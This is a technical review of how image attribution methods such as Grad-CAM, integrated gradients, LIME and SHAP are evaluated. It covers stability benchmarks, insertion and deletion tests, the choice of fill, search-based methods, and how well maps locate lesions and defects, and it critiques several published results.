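*Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) presents a benchmark that alters each image in five ways and compares the maps of the original and altered images only if the network's top class stays the same. It tests integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP (both with a baseline of zeros), Grad-CAM and LIME on four networks, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ConvNeXt-Tiny and ViT-B/16. The images come from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures, enlarged) and COCO (scenes with several objects).

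The final score is the average of three components:

- **Structural similarity** compares the two maps in 11-by-11-pixel windows, and is 1 if they are identical.
- **Rank correlation** compares the order of all the values. The benchmark rescales it from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1, so two unrelated maps score 0.5.
- **Top-100 overlap** is the number of values in both top-100 lists divided by the number in either. A map has 150,528 values, one per pixel and colour channel, so this covers only the top 0.07%.

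Most image pairs never reached the comparison:

| Change to the image | Average share of pairs kept | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 15 degrees | 30.9% | 0–88.1% |
| Shift by 20 pixels | 0.1% | 0–0.6% |
| Brightness × 1.5 | 0.8% | 0–9.0% |
| Random noise | 34.5% | 0–94.4% |
| Strong JPEG compression | 1.0% | 0–11.7% |

These rates are hard to believe for ImageNet. ImageNet classifiers are usually trained on randomly cropped photographs, so a shift of less than a tenth of the image's width shouldn't change nearly every prediction. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar blame the black strip that the shift leaves at the edge, but a fault in the image processing seems at least as likely.

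The benchmark's figures also conflict. The reported average for ImageNet is 63.3%, but the average would be only 40.8% even if every change reached the top of its range. The smallest reported number of pairs in any condition is 553, but 0.6% of the 40,000 ImageNet images is 240. Some of the published averages probably leave out conditions that others include.

The table gives the three components for ImageNet, with the rank correlation converted back to its usual scale, and the final score for all three datasets:

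| Method | Structural similarity | Rank correlation | Top-100 overlap | ImageNet score | CIFAR-10 score | COCO score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.93 | 0.314 | 0.722 | 0.717 | 0.671 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.706 | 0.21 | 0.060 | 0.457 | 0.540 | 0.444 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.681 | 0.14 | 0.037 | 0.429 | 0.494 | 0.426 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.16 | 0.072 | 0.332 | 0.368 | 0.320 |

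Grad-CAM ranked first for every combination of network and dataset. Its lead is too large for the averaging to explain, but Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge that much of it comes from Grad-CAM's coarse grid, which smooths away small changes.

With about 100 regions per image, each LIME region covers roughly 500 pixels, or 1,500 of the map's values, and all the values within a region are equal. The list of the top 100 values is therefore an arbitrary selection from one region. LIME also redraws its regions for the altered image, and its random sampling changes the map even when the image stays the same.

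Rotation scores are low partly because the benchmark compares the maps from before and after rotation pixel by pixel, without turning the second one back. If the object turns by 15 degrees, a faithful map should turn with it, so the benchmark penalises methods that follow the object, especially those with fine detail. This alone may explain the finding that rotations and shifts disturb maps more than noise does (0.497 against 0.557, where higher is steadier). With so few shifted images left, that finding is mostly a comparison of rotation with noise.

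The COCO results show that a map can be stable without being meaningful. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar replaced each network's output layer with a new one for COCO's 80 classes and did no training on the dataset, so the new layer's weights were apparently random. Grad-CAM still scored 0.671 for stability, nearly as high as on ImageNet, even though the network had never learned the classes being explained.

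### Two scores for the same method: 0 and 0.938

Occlusion is a method that slides a blank window across the image and records how much the class score falls at each position. Two benchmarks from 2026 measured its sensitivity on ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, report 0.000, a perfect score. Nishankar and colleagues report 0.938, the third-worst of eleven methods. Other methods change places too:

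| | Kowsar and colleagues | Nishankar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 5,000, correct predictions only | 1,000, right or wrong |
| Scaling of the maps | stretched from 0 to 1 | absolute values, then stretched from 0 to 1 |
| Occlusion | 0.000 | 0.938 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.575 | 0.273 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.350 | 0.887 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.773 | 0.242 |

Occlusion's deterministic window can't be the reason for the zero, although Kowsar and colleagues say it is. A deterministic method gives the same map for the same image, but Max-Sensitivity compares the maps of two different images. Plain gradients are also deterministic, and they score 0.477. Occlusion scores 0.467 on a vision transformer and 0.898 on a ResNet-50 that classifies organs in CT scans. Integrated gradients combined with SmoothGrad, which adds random noise, still scores 0.000 on seven of the ten medical datasets with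 the transformer.

The spread of occlusion's scores on the medical ResNet-50s suggests that each image scored either 0 or 1. If so, scores with an average of $p$ would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The nonzero averages are 0.898, 0.742 and 0.061, which would give standard deviations of 0.30, 0.44 and 0.24, the same as the published values.

An all-or-nothing result is odd for a distance between maps, but stretching each map to the range 0 to 1 could produce it. If the score stays the same whichever part of the image is hidden, the map is flat and stays flat when stretched, while even a slight variation in the second map would be stretched to fill the whole range. This doesn't explain the zero on all the ImageNet photographs, because occlusion did well on them in another of the benchmark's tests, so its maps can't all have been flat. A software fault seems the most likely cause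 of that zero.

The score of 0.938 is also hard to interpret. If it is a plain distance between two 224-by-224 maps with values from 0 to 1, the typical pixel changed by about 0.004, too little to notice. If the software divided that distance by the size of the original map, the change was almost as large as the map itself. Nishankar and colleagues report a score of 523 for another method on one image, and a plain distance between two such maps can't exceed 224, so the software probably divided by something. Neither description of the set-up gives the radius $r$, which alone could change every score in the table.

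The gap between 0 and 0.938 therefore isn't evidence about occlusion. Sensitivity scores from different studies should appear in the same table only if the radius, the number of draws, the scaling and the division all match. The software matters even within one study. When Nishankar and colleagues remade their Grad-CAM maps of 100 images for ViT-B/16 with different code and a different target layer, the average sensitivity fell from 1.94 to 0.27. Outliers can also distort the average. For a variant called Grad-CAM++ on another transformer, one image raised it to 276, while the median was 0.71.

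### Useless maps, and how to run both checks

A constant map has a Max-Sensitivity of 0, and a blob that is always in the centre would score a perfect 1.0 on Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's benchmark. Attention rollout, which multiplies the network's attention weights together layer by layer, comes close to this in practice. It was the steadiest method that Nishankar and colleagues tested on ViT-B/16, with a score of 0.090, but its maps are nearly flat. They are also the same for every target class because the method never uses the class score.

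Running both checks catches more of these cases, though not all:

| Map | Similarity after randomising the model | Similarity after a slight change to the image |
|---|---|---|
| Central blob | 1 | 1 |
| New random scores each time | about 0 | about 0 |
| Random scores with the weights as the seed | about 0 | 1 |
| A useful map | low | high |

The third map passes both checks but is still useless, so only faithfulness tests can rule it out. For the other maps, the gap between the two columns is more informative than either number alone. A method with similarities of 0.85 and 0.9 barely depends on the model, and one with 0.1 and 0.2 is mostly noise.

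The 50 photographs set aside for choosing settings are enough for a first look:

1. Add up the signed scores within fixed regions, and use the rank correlation between regions as the similarity.
2. Randomise all the weights three times and compare each new map with the original. Also put two photographs side by side and explain the class of one. The trained network's map should favour that photograph, and the random network's shouldn't.
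3. Add faint noise to each photograph three times. Keep a pair only if the top class is the same and its probability moved by less than 0.05, and report how many pairs remain. If the test includes rotations or shifts, undo them on the second map before comparing.
4. Run LIME and Kernel SHAP again on the unchanged photographs with new seeds. If noise in the image changes a map no more than a new seed does, the instability comes from sampling.
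5. Report medians, with the central blob and the random map alongside.

With 1,000 trials per map, LIME and Kernel SHAP together need 600,000 passes through each network for steps 2 and 3, not counting the side-by-side photographs. This takes ten minutes at 1,000 images a second.

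## Measuring decisiveness and comprehensiveness

Removal tests hide or reveal image regions in order of their attribution scores and record how the class score changes. Many published rankings of attribution methods are based on these tests.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and co-authors defined two measures for text classifiers, where the units were words. For images, let $f(x)$ be the target's score for the full image and $T_k$ the $k$ highest-scored regions. Then

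$$\text{comprehensiveness}_k = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } T_k)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}_k = f(x) - f(T_k \text{ only})$$

Comprehensiveness should be high, because hiding the evidence should lower the classifier's score. Sufficiency, which measures decisiveness, should be low, because the score should stay up when only the evidence is shown. The name "sufficiency" is easy to misread, because the measure is 0 when the top regions are fully sufficient.

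In the four-region example, Shapley values and integrated gradients both give (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0), so the order is A, B, C, D. The plain gradient gives (0, 0, 0.1, 0), which puts C first and leaves the others tied. Breaking that tie alphabetically gives C, A, B, D.

| Regions marked | A, B, C, D: comprehensiveness | A, B, C, D: sufficiency | C, A, B, D: comprehensiveness | C, A, B, D: sufficiency |
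|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

With one region marked, the gradient's order scores better on comprehensiveness, because B makes up for the loss of A. With two marked, it scores better on sufficiency. Averaged over the three rows, however, the first order is better on both measures (0.57 against 0.37 for comprehensiveness, and 0.07 against 0.27 for sufficiency). A single cut-off can therefore rank the worse map higher.

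### Insertion and deletion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues, who developed RISE, introduced a test that needs no cut-off. Deletion hides the regions one at a time, from the highest-scored to the lowest, and insertion starts from a fully hidden image and reveals them in the same order. Each produces a curve of class scores, and the result is the area under that curve. A better explanation has a smaller area for deletion and a larger one for insertion.

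With $n$ equal steps and scores $s_0, \dots, s_n$, the trapezoid rule gives the area as

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{s_0}{2} + s_1 + \dots + s_{n-1} + \frac{s_n}{2}\right)$$

For A, B, C, D the deletion area is $(0.5 + 1.0 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05)/4 = 0.4625$. The table adds a third order and the average over all 24 possible orders:

| Order | Scores during deletion | Deletion | Scores during insertion | Insertion |
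|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1.0, 1.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4625 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.8375 |
| C, A, B, D | 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.6125 | 0.1, 0.2, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.6875 |
| A, C, B, D | 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.6375 | 0.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.8625 |
| Random | 1.0, 0.975, 0.817, 0.525, 0.1 | 0.717 | 0.1, 0.525, 0.817, 0.975, 1.0 | 0.717 |

No order scores best on both tests. The insertion score is highest for the order A, C, B, D, because B adds nothing once A is visible, but removing A and B first gives the lowest deletion score. The gradient's order does better than random on deletion but worse on insertion.

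Random orders give the same average area in both tests for any classifier, provided the fill and the steps are the same, so comparing the two areas is a quick check on the software. In their breast MRI study, for example, Poolpol and colleagues got 0.512 on deletion and 0.505 on insertion with random orders when they removed patches from the network's computation.

Papers calculate the area in different ways. *Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses the trapezoid rule. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) averages the scores after each step, which would change 0.4625 to 0.35 and 0.8375 to 0.95. The gap between the two methods shrinks as the number of steps grows, from 0.1125 here to 0.009 with 50 steps. A bigger difference is that some papers track the target's probability and others its logit.

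### Infidelity

Insertion and deletion use only the order of the regions. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced together with Max-Sensitivity, also uses the size of the scores. In a version for regions, the test hides a random set $H$ and compares the map's total for that set with the actual fall in the class score:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_H\left[\left(\sum_{i \in H} \phi_i - \bigl(f(x) - f(x \text{ without } H)\bigr)\right)^2\right]$$

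Here $\phi_i$ is region $i$'s score on the map, and a lower test score is better. If all 16 possible sets are equally likely, the Shapley map scores 0.08 and the gradient map 0.16. If the test hides only one region at a time, the Shapley map still scores 0.08, but the gradient map scores a perfect 0. The choice of $H$ therefore determines which map scores better, much as LIME's sampling determines which region ranks first.

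Doubling every value on the Shapley map raises its infidelity from 0.08 to 0.545, although the order of the values stays the same. This is a problem for Grad-CAM, whose values have no fixed scale. A related measure, μFidelity, uses the correlation between the two quantities instead of their squared difference, so rescaling a map doesn't change its score.

### How the fill changes the result

The main weakness of all these tests, which LIME shares, is that hiding regions creates images the model never saw in training, so the score may partly reflect what was used to fill those regions.

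The fill value affects which pixels should be deleted first, even for a linear model, where unfamiliar images are not a problem. Suppose two pixels have brightness 0.6 and 1.0 and weights 2 and 1. Replacing them with black (0) lowers the score by 1.2 and 1.0, so the first pixel should be deleted first. Replacing them with mid-grey (0.5) lowers it by 0.2 and 0.5, so the second pixel should be deleted first. In both cases, integrated gradients gives the best order if its baseline is the fill value. A deletion test therefore favours maps made with the same fill as the test.

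*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for a linear model with a black fill, integrated gradients, occlusion, RISE and the gradient times the input all give the best possible order. It also states that plain gradients and SmoothGrad are best when the fill adds random noise between 0 and 1, but the sign in that proof seems to be wrong. Such noise adds 0.5 on average, so it raises the score wherever the weight is positive, and starting with the largest weights gives the worst deletion area. The paper's broader claim still holds, because the best order differs between the two fills.

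Their main experiment compared more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 11 fills, including single colours, random noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequencies. The ranking by deletion varied greatly between fills. The ranking by insertion was much steadier, though less so on a vision transformer, which they tested with nine fills.

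Picard and colleagues argue that insertion's steady ranking is not a reason to prefer it. At each step, they used the network's features to measure how far the altered image was from the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images close to it. Insertion starts from a completely filled image, so it may mainly give high scores to maps that quickly make the image resemble the training data again. That would explain why the ranking barely depends on the fill, but the experiment didn't test this directly.

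Fills also differ in how well they hide content. Picard and colleagues found that fills that removed more information produced images less like the training data. The network still confidently predicted a class from the fill alone for most of the fills they tried. Other researchers had proposed subtracting deletion from insertion to get a more stable score, but in a test of 10 fills and 12 methods, the ranking of methods still changed with the fill.

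### Replacement and target class in the breast MRI study

Besides the black fill and the removal from the network's computation described earlier, Poolpol and colleagues tested two other fills. They hid patches of 116 test scans in steps of 5% and averaged the deletion areas over three classes (no lesion, benign and malignant):

| Source of the order | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Cut from the computation |
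|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

Gradient Attention Rollout combines a transformer's attention weights with gradients. Its score differs from Grad-CAM's by at most 0.01 under any fill. That is well within the margins of error, so the study doesn't show that the fill changes which of them is better. The random map's score varies much more across fills than theirs do, so the fill mostly changes the gap between useful maps and random ones. HiResCAM looks slightly worse than random with black patches and clearly better without a fill.

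The values in the black column are all close to 1/3, which may not be a coincidence. If black patches made the classifier give the same three probabilities for every scan, the correct class's probability would average exactly 1/3 over the three classes.

The study also tested how much the target class matters. Attention rollout produces the same map for every class, so a direct comparison favors Grad-CAM. For a fairer comparison, Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far below random. They replaced the ReLU with absolute gradients at the same time, so part of the increase may come from handling signs differently.

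They name two other choices that can affect the result, but didn't vary either: the size of the removed patches and whether to track the predicted or the true class. The choice of class matters when the prediction is wrong. If the true class starts with a probability of 0.05, deletion can lower it only slightly, and any map gets a good score. Chen and colleagues left deletion out of their tests on misclassified images for this reason.

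### Remedies and their costs

In ROAR (remove and retrain), by Hooker and colleagues, the tester replaces the highest-scored pixels in every training and test image. The tester then trains a new network on the altered training images, so that the altered test images are familiar to it, and records how much accuracy falls. According to Poolpol and colleagues, several attribution methods did little better on this test than ranking pixels at random.

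Retraining takes a lot of computation. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so making LIME maps for all of them with 1,000 trials each would take 1.28 billion passes, or about 15 days at 1,000 images a second. Testing four attribution methods at five removal levels then requires training 20 new networks. A more serious problem is that the maps explain the original network, but the accuracy is measured on a new one. Suppose D is a watermark that reveals the class, but the original network ignores it. The new network can learn to use D, so accuracy stays high after A, B and C are removed, and a correct map gets a bad score. ROAR measures how much information about the label the marked pixels held, whether or not the original network used it.

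ROAD (remove and debias) keeps the original network and uses a smoother fill. It replaces each hidden pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so scattered holes nearly disappear. This adds little computation, but a large hidden area becomes a smooth patch that still looks unnatural. Like LIME's default fill, the neighbour average can preserve the evidence.

Image generators produce more convincing fills and make this second problem worse. Picard and colleagues discuss a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map marks the snow, but the generator replaces it with more snow, so the classifier's score doesn't fall. In another of their examples, a random mask and a structured one produced nearly the same reconstructed picture, so both maps would get about the same deletion score.

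Their own solution is to make a separate blank image for each network. They adjust an image until the features entering the final layer are close to zero, while keeping its mix of coarse and fine detail at the average for the dataset. This gave a better trade-off between removing information and staying close to the training data than the standard fills. However, the optimisation may not find the best image, it needs access to the network's internals, and a patch cut from the result still creates edges where it meets the photograph.

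Vision transformers allow a cleaner test because the tester can remove a patch from the attention computation instead of replacing its pixels. Convolutional networks have no direct equivalent, so scores from the two kinds of network aren't comparable.

None of these remedies works in every case. The most practical is to run the test with several different fills, though this multiplies the number of passes by the number of fills. If the top-scoring method changes with the fill, the test doesn't show which method is best.

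### Removing pixels or regions

Two published results for integrated gradients on ResNet-101 differ widely. Chen and colleagues report a deletion area of 0.052 and an insertion area of 0.148. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.335 and 0.506. Both studies used 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs.

The most likely reason is the size of the removed units. Gu and colleagues combined the pixel scores within 50 superpixels before the test, while Chen and colleagues probably removed individual pixels. An integrated gradients map is a scatter of bright dots, so removing pixels in its order leaves small holes across the whole object. The score collapses early, perhaps because the holes ruin the texture and not because those pixels mattered most. Insertion shows the network isolated dots on a black background, which it can't recognise.

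In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, integrated gradients had the best deletion area of all the methods but the worst insertion area, so it would rank first if only deletion were reported. To interpret a deletion area of 0.052, a reader would need the area from deleting pixels in random order, which might be almost as low.

### Searching for small sufficient sets

Some methods search directly for a small set of parts that keeps the prediction, instead of scoring every part and testing the order afterwards.

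*DD-CAM* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2026) adapts delta debugging, a technique programmers use to find the part of an input that makes software crash. It works on a network's internal parts, which are channels in a convolutional network and patch tokens in a transformer. DD-CAM splits the parts into two groups and switches off one group at a time. If the predicted class stays the same, it discards that group and repeats the process with the rest. If it can't discard either group, it tries smaller groups. It stops when removing any single remaining part would change the prediction. The resulting set is called 1-minimal, though a smaller set that preserves the prediction may still exist.

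Applied to the four-region example, with the prediction holding as long as the score exceeds 0.5, the search goes as follows:

1. Hide A and B. The score is 0.2, so they can't both go.
2. Hide C and D. The score is 0.9, so discard them.
3. Hide A. The score is still 0.9, so discard A.
4. Only B remains, and hiding it changes the prediction.

B alone is decisive, with a sufficiency of 0.1, but its comprehensiveness is 0. A different starting split could have returned A instead. A reader who sees only B marked can't tell that A would have done as well.

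For networks such as ResNet-50, where each channel contributes separately to the logits, DD-CAM saves time by testing each channel once. Khadka and colleagues claim the same 1-minimal guarantee for this shortcut, but the guarantee can fail. Suppose three channels change the target class's lead over the runner-up by +2, +1 and −2. DD-CAM keeps the first two channels, because removing either one eliminates the lead, and then discards the third. The lead is now 3, and either remaining channel could be removed without losing it.

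DD-CAM draws a map by adding up the surviving channels or tokens, each weighted by how much the logit falls without it. A small set of channels doesn't guarantee a small marked area, since one channel can respond across much of the image. Transformers add another complication because DD-CAM never hides the class token, which has already collected evidence from the patches in earlier layers.

Khadka and colleagues compared DD-CAM with seven Grad-CAM-like methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using the Average Drop metric. Domeniconi and colleagues had found that a nearly constant map did about as well as real methods on this metric. On convolutional networks with a simple final layer, DD-CAM scored 0.139 and Grad-CAM 0.153, where lower is better. DD-CAM took about 1.5 seconds per image and Grad-CAM 0.024 seconds, so the gain is small for the extra time.

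On vision transformers the scores were 0.083 and 0.785. Grad-CAM's poor result is hard to reconcile with the breast MRI study, where it was among the best methods on a transformer. The choice of layer or an implementation detail may explain part of the difference.

LiMA, the method Chen and colleagues propose, divides the image into about 49 regions (superpixels) and ranks all of them. It gives a set of regions a high value if those regions alone produce features that match the target class and the rest of the image doesn't. Two smaller terms in the value favour confident predictions and regions that differ from one another. LiMA builds the ranking greedily, at each step adding the region that raises the value most.

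Greedy ranking of 49 regions takes 1,225 evaluations. LiMA lowers this to about 768 by also picking the least important region from eight candidates at each step, so the ranking grows from both ends. On ImageBind, a large model that handles images, text and sound, this reduced the time per image from 32 seconds to 20. The insertion area fell from 0.810 to 0.746, and the deletion area barely changed.

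Chen and colleagues claim that their search always comes within a known distance of the best possible value. That requires a region's gain to stay the same or shrink as the set grows. Gu and colleagues showed that the main objective doesn't behave this way. If $G(X)$ is the score when only the set $X$ is visible and $U$ is the full set of regions, the objective is

$$F(X) = G(X) + G(U) - G(U \setminus X)$$

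With this formula, a region's gain when it joins first equals its gain when it joins last, so if the gain shrinks in between, it has to grow again. Greedy search can still work well, but we have to measure how well it does rather than rely on the guarantee. It works in the four-region example, where the gains are 0.8 for A and B, 0.2 for C and 0 for D, so it returns A, B, C, D.

### Scoring a method by what it optimises

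LiMA's objective is close to insertion and deletion combined, so its high scores on those tests are partly built in. An experiment by Chen and colleagues makes the link visible. They ran the search on ImageBind with only one main term at a time:

| Term used in the search | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| The regions alone match the class | 0.257 | 0.632 |
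| The image without them doesn't | 0.103 | 0.560 |
| Both | 0.129 | 0.740 |

Each term mainly improves the test it resembles. On ResNet-101, LiMA had an insertion area of 0.654, compared with 0.492 for RISE. It scored 0.420 on μFidelity, which the search doesn't optimise directly, below the plain gradient's 0.456. But on face recognition LiMA also had the highest μFidelity score, so optimisation doesn't explain all of its advantage.

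Schinagl and colleagues train a second neural network to produce maps with good deletion and insertion scores. A network can't learn directly through a sort of the pixels, because a small change in the map's values either swaps two pixels or does nothing. They therefore replace the sort with a smooth approximation, which allows each pixel to be partly hidden. They also rank regions on grids of varying size, partly to stop the network from exploiting pixel-level shortcuts. The need for this precaution suggests that a map can score well through arrangements of pixels that happen to disrupt the classifier.

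A search can also find evidence for a class the model did not predict. Chen and colleagues took photographs that the image-and-text model CLIP had misclassified and searched for regions supporting the correct class. With at most a quarter of the image visible, the highest confidence in the correct class averaged 0.568. Those regions are sufficient for the correct class when shown alone, even though CLIP misclassified the full image.

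Search methods are useful for finding the smallest patch that keeps a prediction. But a good insertion score shows only that the search succeeded, so a claim that the map is more faithful than LIME's needs a test that the search didn't optimise for. Repeating the test with a different fill for the hidden pixels helps, but testing on images where the correct explanation is known is better.

### Where each family tends to fail

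Chen and colleagues ran LIME, Kernel SHAP, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients on two collections of faces, with 2,000 images each, and on 600 photographs of birds. Each cell gives deletion first and insertion second:

| Method | Celeb-A (faces) | VGG-Face2 (faces) | CUB-200-2011 (birds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.287 / 0.372 | 0.310 / 0.473 | 0.081 / 0.722 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.068 / 0.358 | 0.075 / 0.540 | 0.169 / 0.526 |
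| LIME | 0.148 / 0.525 | 0.203 / 0.619 | 0.107 / 0.681 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.141 / 0.525 | 0.212 / 0.613 | 0.102 / 0.676 |

Grad-CAM is best on both tests for birds but has the worst deletion area for faces. Integrated gradients has the worst deletion area for birds and the best for faces. Testing on either dataset alone would have given a clear ranking, but the two rankings contradict each other.

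Grad-CAM tends to do well when the evidence is one compact object, since its smooth blob reveals the object in one piece. It is less comprehensive when the evidence is several small, separate parts, such as the bird parts it missed in FunnyBirds. Faces may be difficult for the same reason. The face images were only 112 pixels wide, so a standard ResNet's grid would be about 4 by 4, too coarse to separate an eye from a cheek.

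At pixel level, integrated gradients usually does worse on decisiveness than on comprehensiveness, because the highest-scoring pixels are too scattered to be recognisable on their own. Comprehensiveness suffers when the evidence is the same colour as the baseline, because those pixels score zero and are deleted late. A test that fills deleted pixels with the baseline colour can't detect this omission, because the pixels don't change.

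LIME and Kernel SHAP stay within 0.01 of each other throughout the table. They do poorly on decisiveness because they split credit among interchangeable regions. If any one of five regions is enough to add 0.8 to the score and a sixth adds 0.2, the sixth ranks first even with Shapley values, because each of the five gets only 0.16. Kernel SHAP's default limit of 10 regions reduces comprehensiveness, because all the other regions tie at zero and deletion removes them in an arbitrary order.

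### A recommended protocol

These steps continue the design with 500 photographs and three networks, and use its shared regions, signed totals and controls:

1. **Remove regions.** Hide or reveal the shared regions one at a time. Break ties at random, since alphabetical or top-left-first order can favour one method.
2. **Choose three fills.** Use the blurred copy that the maps used, the dataset's average colour, and ROAD's neighbour average. For the transformer, cut patches from the attention computation as a fourth test, with square patches as the regions.
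3. **Check each fill.** Give the network images that consist only of the fill. Drop the fill if the network confidently names a class, or if hiding a few random regions is enough to collapse the score.
4. **Track the right score.** Record the predicted class's logit, which the maps explain, and its probability, which is easier to compare with published work.
5. **Report both criteria.** Give sufficiency and insertion for decisiveness, and comprehensiveness and deletion for the other. Use cut-offs of 5, 10 and 25 regions, and don't merge the results into one number.
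6. **Compare with random orders.** Report how far each method improves on them under the same fill. Check that their insertion and deletion areas agree.
7. **Require agreement.** Say that one method beats another on a criterion only if the 95% interval for the difference lies on the same side of zero under every fill that passed step 3.
8. **Treat search methods separately.** Score DD-CAM or LiMA with a fill that the search didn't use, and on FunnyBirds, before comparing them with the rest.

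With five seeds each for LIME, Kernel SHAP and the random control, there are 20 orders per image. Each order needs two curves of 50 steps for each of three fills, which makes 6,000 passes per image, or 9 million for 500 photographs and three networks. At 1,000 images a second, this takes two and a half hours, less than a third of the time needed to make the maps.

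## Testing the response to anomalies

A test of how a map responds to an anomaly, such as a tumour or a scratched part, can measure three different things: whether the map highlights the abnormal region, whether it explains why the input is abnormal, and whether it responds to an abnormal feature that the model doesn't use. A map that highlighted every unusual object would find anomalies well, but it would also highlight stickers that have no effect on the model's score.

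### Finding lesions and defects

Researchers test whether maps find an abnormal region by comparing them with outlines drawn by experts. Saporta and colleagues published an influential benchmark of this kind for chest X-rays in 2022. The maps located findings less accurately than a separate group of radiologists did.

Newer results on the same images are similar. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A map scored a hit if its highest value fell inside the expert's outline. On 520 findings from Stanford Hospital, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 57.5% for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for the transformer. Radiologists who marked one point per finding scored 88.8%.

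Over all the outlined findings, the hit rates also varied by hospital:

| Network | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi (two hospitals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 48.7% | 54.1% | 32.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 18.8% | 36.8% | 22.4% |

The type of finding mattered even more. For DenseNet-121, the hit rate was 96.4% for enlarged hearts at NIH and 5.3% for thickening of the lung lining in Hanoi. The heart is large and close to the middle of the image, so a heatmap that always highlighted the center would probably score a hit too.

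A low hit rate can mean that the map missed the lesion or that the network did. When Chapagai and colleagues counted only the findings that DenseNet-121 had detected, its hit rate at Stanford rose from 54.1% to 68.7%, as expected if the network relied on the lesion for its correct detections. The transformer's hit rate fell from 36.8% to 15.1%, and they concluded that Grad-CAM explains this transformer poorly. They scored only Grad-CAM against the outlines, so the results don't show whether LIME, SHAP or integrated gradients would find lesions more often.

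Research on factory defects mostly uses anomaly detectors instead of classifiers. An anomaly detector learns from normal images and scores how far a new image departs from them. *Explainable Anomaly Detection in Images and Videos* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) lists results on MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of materials and products such as carpets, bottles and screws. The results are given as pixel AUROC, the chance that a random defective pixel scores higher than a random normal one. The averages range from 0.86 for a method that takes gradients inside an image-reconstruction network to 0.986 for CFLOW-AD, a generative model.

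These figures aren't comparable with the X-ray hit rates, although they look much better. Suppose a defect covers 1% of a 224-by-224 image, and a map ranks 5% of the normal pixels (about 2,480) above every defective pixel and the rest below. Its pixel AUROC is 0.95, even though its highest-scored pixel is outside the defect.

The methods in that comparison are designed to find defects, and they don't include LIME, SHAP or integrated gradients. An ordinary classifier has a different task. If it labels a cracked hazelnut "hazelnut", the crack may have no effect on the score, and a faithful map should then leave it dark. An anomaly detector is therefore a better tool for finding cracks than an attribution map, which is better suited to finding out what affected the label.

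Some inspection systems use classifiers trained to recognise defects. *Explainable AI for Visual Inspection* (2025), a review of 75 industrial and medical studies, found that no method was best in every setting. Gradient methods such as Grad-CAM were fast enough for near real-time use, but their explanations were coarse. SHAP and LIME gave more detail but were slower and less robust.

### Why a map of the prediction can't explain a deviation

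Suppose a model predicts a building's energy use from sensor readings, and one day the building uses far more than predicted. An engineer will want to know which reading is responsible for the gap. Idé and Abe (2023), in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, prove that LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients can't answer this question. They call these methods "deviation-agnostic" because the methods explain the prediction $f(x)$, which doesn't depend on the observed value $y$.

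An obvious fix is to explain the deviation, $f(x) - y$, instead of the prediction. Idé and Abe show that this changes nothing:

- Integrated gradients uses the rate at which the output changes with each input. Subtracting the fixed number $y$ doesn't affect that rate.
- Shapley values are averages of differences between two outputs. Both outputs contain $-y$, so it cancels.
- LIME fits a linear formula to many trials. Subtracting $y$ lowers every trial by the same amount, which changes the formula's constant term but none of its coefficients.

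For example, if a model computes $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2$ and the readings are 3 and 1, the prediction is 7. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients and Shapley values both attribute 6 to the first input and 1 to the second. LIME for numerical data varies the readings slightly and returns the slopes, 2 and 1.

| Observed value | Gap from the prediction | Integrated gradients and Shapley values of $f(x) - y$ | LIME | Likelihood compensation |
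|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 6, 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 12 | +5 | 6, 1 | 2, 1 | +2, +1 |
| 2 | −5 | 6, 1 | 2, 1 | −2, −1 |

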